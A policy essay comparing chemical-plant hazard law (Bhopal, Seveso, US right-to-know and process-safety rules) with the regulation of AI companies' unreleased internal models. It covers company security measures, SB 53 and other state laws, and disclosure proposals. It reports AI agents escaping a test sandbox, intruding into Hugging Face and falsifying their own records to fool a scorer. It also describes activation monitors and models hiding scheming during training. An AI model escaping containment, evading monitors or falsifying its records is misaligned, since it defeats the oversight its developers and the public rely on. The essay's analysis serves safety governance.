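A company that needs to keep a model can still limit how many copies run and what they can reach. In April, before any of the summer's incidents became public, Anthropic put much of the company to work on security. It reduced the number of people and automated programs with permanent access to systems that hold model weights, and it set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic unless someone had specifically allowed it. It also retired old configurations and shared services, which, of the four strategies, is closest to simplifying.

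OpenAI did much the same after the Hugging Face intrusion. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges. It also redesigned its network so that a break-in at one point should not be enough to reach the internet. It initially stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and let each one resume only after checking it.

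Some of the new protection does not make the hazard smaller. OpenAI now has detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automatic investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A chemical engineer would call this an active safety system, like a sprinkler. It can fail, and it has to keep working as long as the model runs.

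Monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, so 100 chips running agents need roughly another 20. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimate that the computing used to investigate the intrusion cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is 0.3% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The full cost to OpenAI was higher because of engineering work and delay, but the comparison illustrates the National Research Council's point about neighbours. A company that counted only its own costs might well decide that a rare intrusion into somebody else's servers was cheaper than permanent monitoring.

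Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the company's conditions for returning to their old work. But the effort largely missed safety tests, particularly those run by other organisations, and Anthropic's incidents happened in such tests. Reducing what models could reach elsewhere in the business did little to make these tests safer.

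Permissions can also be reduced only so far. A coding agent that can't change code is useless, and a model that does AI research has to be able to start experiments. DuPont eliminated its MIC tank and could still use MIC for everything it had before, whereas an AI company that restricts an agent's access usually loses some of the agent's intended uses.

### Postponing the next model

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay to the company's next model. Pretraining will start in January instead of November, at least six weeks late, so that Anthropic can improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision and that more than 100 technical staff have moved from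 developing models to projects such as alignment. Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

During the delay, nobody can steal the new model or lose control of it, because it doesn't exist yet. Security work is also easier, because if Anthropic finds a weakness in its servers, it can fix the weakness with no risk that somebody has already copied the new weights.

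The delay does not affect the models Anthropic already has, but the company is also limiting what new ones may do. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. Testers will have far more time than they did in the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, though how much they find will depend on how many long sessions they run.

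So far the delay seems to have cost Anthropic little. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. One rise is weak evidence about what a longer delay would cost, especially if competitors kept training. Earlier pauses were also short. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company stopped its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after the July disclosures. By September it had resumed most of this training with new safeguards.

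The AI Futures Project welcomed the latest delay but thinks it falls far short of what is needed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The project does not believe researchers are within a year or two of knowing with confidence how to align AI far more capable than people. It wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments seek an international agreement, because the American lead over China is much too short for the United States to slow down alone for years.

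Amodei thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. His position requires safeguards that improve as fast as the models do. Lifland doubts they will, and six weeks of preparation can't settle the question. If Anthropic starts pretraining in January, it will again have a growing set of weights to protect, and it will learn what the model is like only as training proceeds.

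## Rules triggered by release and rules triggered by possession

Anthropic decided on its six-week delay by itself. Neither American nor European law requires a company to wait before it starts pretraining, or to get permission to run a model that stays on its own servers. Chemical companies, by contrast, face one set of rules when they want to sell a product and another once a site holds more than a certain amount of a dangerous substance, whatever they plan to do with it.

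### Pesticide registration

In the United States, the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, which dates from 1947, generally bars companies from selling a pesticide that the EPA has not registered. The agency examines the product's contents, the claims on its label and whether ordinary use causes unreasonable harm. Applicants also have to describe how they make the product, largely so that the agency can judge which impurities might remain. The EPA's reviewers would therefore have been interested in a trace of MIC in a bag of Sevin, but their review did not cover the MIC in the tanks at Institute, and a registration for carbaryl put no limit on it.

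For a gardener, this is a sensible test. For somebody living beside the plant, it examines the wrong substance.

### Thresholds for what a site holds

European governments began regulating stocks of dangerous chemicals before Bhopal. In July 1976 a chemical plant near the Italian town of Seveso released a cloud containing dioxin, a very toxic and unintended by-product. The first Seveso directive followed in 1982, and the European Community tightened it in 1987. Under the current version, from 2012, a site with enough MIC must write a safety report, prepare an emergency plan and inform its neighbours. The directive also counts substances that a site doesn't normally hold but could foreseeably produce if a process went out of control.

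The US Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986, after Bhopal and a leak at Institute in August 1985 that sent more than 100 people to hospital. Under the Act, a site with 500 pounds or more of MIC must notify the state and work with local emergency planners. Every year it must report the largest amount it held at any time, the average daily amount, and where and how it stored the substance. If 10 pounds or more escapes beyond the site, the operator must report the release immediately, even if nobody is hurt.

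In 1990 Congress went further and amended the Clean Air Act to name MIC as one of the substances whose accidental release the EPA had to guard against. The amendments led to two rules. The 1992 process safety rule from OSHA, the federal agency for workplace safety, requires employers to study what could go wrong, review the study at least every five years, and check the safety of a change before making it. They must also start investigating within 48 hours any incident that caused a catastrophic release or reasonably could have. The EPA's 1996 risk management rule mainly protects a plant's neighbours. It requires a company to work out the worst release its plant could produce and file a plan for preventing and handling accidents.

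Each of the four laws states a quantity of MIC, and the last column compares it with the 41 tonnes in tank 610 on the night of the leak.

| Rule | Threshold for MIC | In kilograms | Tank 610 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA process safety rule | 250 pounds | 113 | 362 |
| Seveso III directive | 0.15 tonnes | 150 | 273 |
| US right-to-know act | 500 pounds | 227 | 181 |
| EPA risk management rule | 10,000 pounds | 4,536 | 9 |

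None of these figures depends on sales, so a site with 41 tonnes of MIC has the same duties whether or not it has customers.

The thresholds also give companies a reason to keep less. At Institute's peak rate of 50 tonnes a day, MIC could spend only

0.113 ÷ 50 × 1,440 ≈ 3.3 minutes

in the process before the stock passed OSHA's figure. DuPont's process at LaPorte, with a few pounds of MIC at any moment, would be below all four. Bayer's reduced maximum of 40,000 pounds was still above all four, so that reduction made the plant safer without relieving the company of any of these duties.

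### Contained intermediates under REACH

Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, a company's duties also depend on how it handles a substance. A company that makes a tonne or more of an ordinary substance a year must register it and supply test results, with more extensive tests required at higher tonnages. If an intermediate stays on the site where it was made, the company has to submit only the information it already has. If the intermediate travels to another site, the company must also supply basic test data above 1,000 tonnes a year. Intermediates that never leave the reaction equipment are exempt from REACH.

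The lighter duty applies only if the manufacturer confirms that its equipment rigorously contains the substance throughout the substance's life, including during cleaning, maintenance and waste treatment, and that only trained people handle it. Otherwise, the ordinary requirements apply.

REACH requires less testing of a contained intermediate because people need to know less about what a substance would do to them if they never come into contact with it. This is true only while the containment works. On the night of the Bhopal leak, doctors needed the kind of information that successful containment would have made unnecessary. REACH leaves such accidents to the Seveso rules, which assume that a tank can fail, so a company that contains an intermediate still has to plan for its escape.

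Under AI law, a company that doesn't release a model similarly avoids many of the duties that come with release. The conditions are looser, though, because the company generally doesn't have to show that the model is contained.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 is closer to pesticide registration than to the Seveso directives. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to companies that place them on the EU market, which means supplying them there in the course of business. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations counts as posing systemic risk unless the company shows otherwise. The company must test such a model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

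It is disputed whether rules on deploying AI models cover internal use. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the EU and the United States, and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. According to Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts*, Apollo then argued in a policy memorandum that the AI Act in particular covers internal use, and addressed possible exceptions and objections.

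The Act's wording supports arguments both for and against covering unreleased models. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for their own use. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, exempts a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes the training data for a product is arguably essential to that product. The arguments against coverage are that "putting into service" refers to systems, whereas the duties about systemic risk attach to models, and that a recital can help interpret a duty but can't create one. The exclusion for research also covers much of what AI companies do with their newest models.

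A third argument depends on what counts as one model. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The provider's duties may therefore extend to an internal version that comes from the same run as a model on sale in Europe.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, covers internal use more fully. It asks companies to assess risks throughout a model's life, with lighter tests at points during development. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that a company's report on a model describe how the company has used the model, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. But the report is due when the company brings the model to market, so there may never be one for a model used only internally. Companies that follow the Code must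 also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

OpenAI's prototype was probably outside the Act before the July incident, because OpenAI had built it for research and did not intend to release it. The best argument for coverage would be that the prototype shared a pretraining run with a product. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, so OpenAI's duties for it did not depend on how the dispute about internal use is settled. But the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August, about three weeks after the intrusion.

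### California's SB 53

California's rules on internal models were the clearest in force in July. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, uses both triggers. A company must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a frontier model, which means making it available to a third party. But the law defines catastrophic risk as arising from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", and "storage" covers weights that nobody is running.

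The risk must be a foreseeable danger that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

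Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from outsiders and insiders, how it reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including risk from models that get around oversight. Each of METR's three channels falls under one of these requirements. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

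These rules apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A prototype about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol very likely passed that figure, so SB 53 probably covered it before the incident. OpenAI had to have and follow a framework that applied to the prototype. It did not have to test the prototype in any particular way, leave its filters on, monitor the tests or tell the state that the prototype existed. OpenAI could say that it was not using the prototype extensively, since only a few staff used it.

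The duty to send summaries covers only assessments that a company has made. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that without minimum requirements, a company has a reason to assess its models less rigorously or not at all.

Much therefore depends on what a company writes in its own framework. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) in July thought that, on a plain reading, the models in the Hugging Face attack had reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's policy, although Fortune notes that the wording is vague enough to dispute. If he is right, SB 53 may have turned a voluntary promise into a legal duty that OpenAI failed to meet. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which equals about 40 minutes of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion.

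A threshold that an AI company writes for itself can still have an effect before release, although a chemical company cannot choose its own threshold for MIC. In August, OpenAI judged that its forthcoming model Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability and paused some internal work on the model until stronger security controls were in place, according to another article by Fortune (2026).

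### Reporting the July incident

SB 53 also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services testified that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The public learned of it because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. A developer has to report stolen weights under that heading only if the theft leads to death or injury, however capable the model is. A factory has to report 10 pounds of escaped MIC even if nobody has fallen ill.

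The fourth kind, which doesn't require harm, covers a model that uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law makes an exception for evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes the exception to cover the test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, because the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, and their reading fits the text better. They still doubt that the incident met every part of the definition, especially the increase in catastrophic risk.

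Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before investigators from METR and Redwood reported that agents had falsified parts of their own records. That finding makes deception easier to establish, though the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer. It does not settle whether the attack showed a greater risk of mass death or a billion dollars in damage. Arnold and Llerena point out that a report is supposed to provide the information needed to answer such a question, so it makes little sense to require the answer before the report.

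The law's whistleblower section defines a critical safety incident more broadly than its reporting section does, because it also includes the theft of weights that leads to property damage. An employee could therefore encounter a critical safety incident under the whistleblower section that the company has no duty to report under the reporting section.

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier, stricter bill by Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and a means of shutting a model down. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed it would have covered the July incident. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants California to strengthen SB 53, including its protections against models that get around security controls during development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 18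 November, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight.

### New York and Illinois

Neither New York's RAISE Act nor Illinois's SB 315 could have helped in July 2026, because both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both borrow heavily from California's law, including its definition of catastrophic risk and its provisions on unreleased weights and internal use. These appear in the amended RAISE Act bill that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in January and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315. The laws differ mostly in who checks the companies and who sees the results.

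| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Schedule for summaries on internal use | Every three months, or set by the company | Every three months, or agreed with the state | Every three months, or set by the company |
| Express power to share those summaries with other government bodies | No | Yes | No |
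| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

New York's power to share summaries could matter more than its shorter deadline. Arnold and Llerena argue that assessments of internal models are among the most likely sources of information about national security, and that a state agency often lacks the expertise to act on them. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can pass the summaries to an agency with that expertise.

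Illinois has the rule that most resembles a permit for possession. From 2027, a large company may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. If this rule had applied to OpenAI's prototype, the company would have needed a current statement before working on it in Illinois. But the statement covers matters such as the company's names, offices and principal owners, so the state would not have learned from it what the prototype could do.

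The Illinois audits may be more useful when they begin. An auditor will get access to the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted ones. It will assess whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks, including those for internal use, but not whether the framework itself is good.

The July attack went unreported in California because of how the state defines a critical safety incident. All three laws use that definition, so a 72-hour deadline would have made no difference.

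### Federal review before release

The federal government has concentrated on release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of frontier models with a 30-day review period. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes the policy commentator Dave Kasten, who called the period a reasonable compromise but thought a bigger question was what the government would learn about internal use. He noted that Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for about a month before the government knew of it.

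The White House finished the rules for this testing around the end of July and decided not to publish them. Outsiders know about them from press reports, which Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* brings together. The framework applies to models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. Officials encourage companies to wait until a model is "as close to public release as possible" before sharing it. Once a company has shared the model, its employees may no longer use it.

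According to Transformer, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, objected that this could push companies to run earlier, less safe versions internally instead of the ones they eventually release. While officials examined the nearly finished version, staff who still wanted the model's abilities would have to use a version from before the last improvements. If the ban lasted the full 30 days and a company released a model every three months, its staff would spend about a third of the year on earlier versions.

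The objection is persuasive on the facts as reported, though nobody outside the process can check them against the framework. It also has a precedent at Institute, where having to re-register pesticides made safer ways of producing MIC less attractive. Checks on a product can discourage improvements inside the factory. In this case, the government could solve the problem fairly simply by letting staff continue to use the version under review.

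Schulman's argument does not apply to every delay. Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model to improve others, but this wait comes at the start of internal use, when the alternative is an older model whose faults the staff already know. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB* that SB 27, a California bill Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December, would require a similar delay before new models are used for AI research and would limit the share of computing that goes to such research. Mowshowitz endorses the bill, although he would have considered it too risky a year earlier.

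OpenAI's prototype would have been outside the federal review in any case. The review was voluntary, the White House had not finished the rules, and OpenAI had no plans to release the model.

A federal law could reduce what states can do about internal models. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would require frontier developers to hire licensed outside auditors to judge whether their measures against catastrophic risk were adequate, which goes beyond the Illinois audits. In exchange, the draft would override state laws on the "development" of AI models for three years, while allowing laws on their "deployment". States could still pass rules triggered by release, but would have to leave rules triggered by possession to the federal government, which had not yet passed any.

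### The case against possession rules

The simplest objection to a rule triggered by possession is the work of complying with it, since it could apply to hundreds of checkpoints, most of which nobody will run again. A rule triggered by release applies to only a handful of events a year, which companies prepare for anyway. Chemical law avoids this problem by ignoring small amounts and by regulating the site instead of each drum. An AI rule could similarly cover a company's internal use as a whole, with extra duties only when a new model is clearly more capable or has wider access.

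The need for secrecy is harder to deal with. A company that reports its newest model tells thieves what to look for, and a description of its monitoring could help people evade it, as well as any misaligned model that later reads the description. Rivals could learn that a large training run had begun. Charnock and colleagues also worry that competitors might hurry if they learn that a company is shifting towards automated research.

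American chemical law has dealt with both trade secrets and security risks. The right-to-know act lets a company keep a chemical's identity from the public if it is a trade secret, but doctors can still get it to treat a patient. In 1999, Congress restricted public access to the worst-case scenarios in companies' risk management plans because it worried that terrorists might use them, though people can still read them in government reading rooms. In both cases, officials and emergency planners kept the information they needed.

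Testers may also be able to examine a model without receiving a copy that somebody could steal. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes a trial in which outside evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose contents stay encrypted even while it is working. The evaluators never saw the weights, and Google never saw their questions. The enclave added less than 5% to the computing required, and most of the cost was in legal agreements and checking code. But the evaluators could not inspect all the code, and the model was small enough to run on one chip. A test in an enclave also can't show what a company's own agents have permission to do.

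The deepest objection is that AI has no unit as clear as a tonne. Inspectors can measure how much MIC is in a tank, and twice as much can do roughly twice the harm. The AI laws count training operations instead. To see how much 10²⁶ is, suppose that one H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Then the threshold is

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

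OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million such chips at the end of 2025. If it could have used them all for one training run, the run would have passed the threshold in less than two days.

The count of training operations is useful for separating the largest developers from everybody else, and a company can estimate it before training begins. It is a poor measure of danger because it stays the same when a company removes a model's filters, gives the model the passwords to a cluster or runs 10,000 copies of it. Under the state laws, the saved weights also become a "frontier model" when the total passes 10²⁶ during a training run, even if nothing about the model changes at that moment.

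Measuring a chemical in tonnes does not settle where the threshold should be, however. Regulators agree on how to weigh MIC, yet the highest threshold in the four chemical laws is 40 times the lowest. Each agency had to decide whom it was protecting and how much risk to accept. Since 1990 the US Clean Air Act has also placed a general duty on sites that handle extremely hazardous substances, in any amount, to identify the hazards, run the plant safely and limit the consequences of an accident. But a company may not learn exactly what this duty required until after something has gone wrong. A similar duty for AI developers would need inspectors who knew enough to apply it, but it would not need a perfect unit of measurement.

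### Disclosure about internal models

Charnock and colleagues propose something less demanding than a permit. Their paper, which they presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, lists what companies should disclose about models that do important internal work. The items cover the models' capabilities, what staff use them for, the safeguards on them and how the company governs their use. Because a full answer would be a burden, the paper picks out four questions to start with:

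1. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
2. How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones?
3. What safeguards do the internal models have?
4. What share of changes to the training of frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

In July, regulators would have learned from an honest answer to the second question that OpenAI had a model trained to be unusually persistent. Honest answers to the first and third might have revealed that OpenAI monitored most of its internal coding agents but not the ones in its hacking tests, if anybody had asked specifically about tests.

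The reports that Charnock and colleagues suggest might have come too late. They propose one every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of internal models changes significantly. Only 64 days passed between the first attempt to break into OpenAI's package store, on 8 May, and the start of the intrusion into Hugging Face, on 11 July. A regulator could have received one report before the first attempt and the next after the intrusion was over. An earlier report would have depended on OpenAI recognising that something significant had happened, which its staff were slow to do.

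Charnock and colleagues consider some items that come close to a chemical inventory: the number of internal deployments active at one time, how long each has been running and the length of the tasks they perform. They set these aside, ranking them below questions about what the models do and how closely people watch them. That was reasonable in April, but the July incident makes the numbers look more important. Hundreds of agents that could leave one another messages were more dangerous than the same agents working alone, and a regulator who knew only their tasks would not have seen the difference. The right-to-know act requires companies to report each year the largest amount of a chemical on site as well as the average, and an AI company could report its agents in the same way.

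Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public a summary and keeping sensitive details for regulators and trusted evaluators. They do not analyse the cost, but expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to compile a list of its internal models. On 29 July, OpenAI discovered another checkpoint that it should already have shut down, which suggests that such a list would also help the company itself.

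Outsiders still can't easily verify the answers. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable ones made in good faith, but someone first has to discover that a statement is false. METR's assessment of four companies' internal agents depended on the companies' consent. Apollo has proposed that outside assessors go further and examine checkpoints, training data and how the company responded to warning signs during a training run. According to MINT Lab, Apollo argues that a model may show signs of scheming halfway through training and then learn to hide them, so that a test of the finished version finds nothing. Such an assessment could run alongside training without delaying a release, and it could also cover a model that the company never intended to release.
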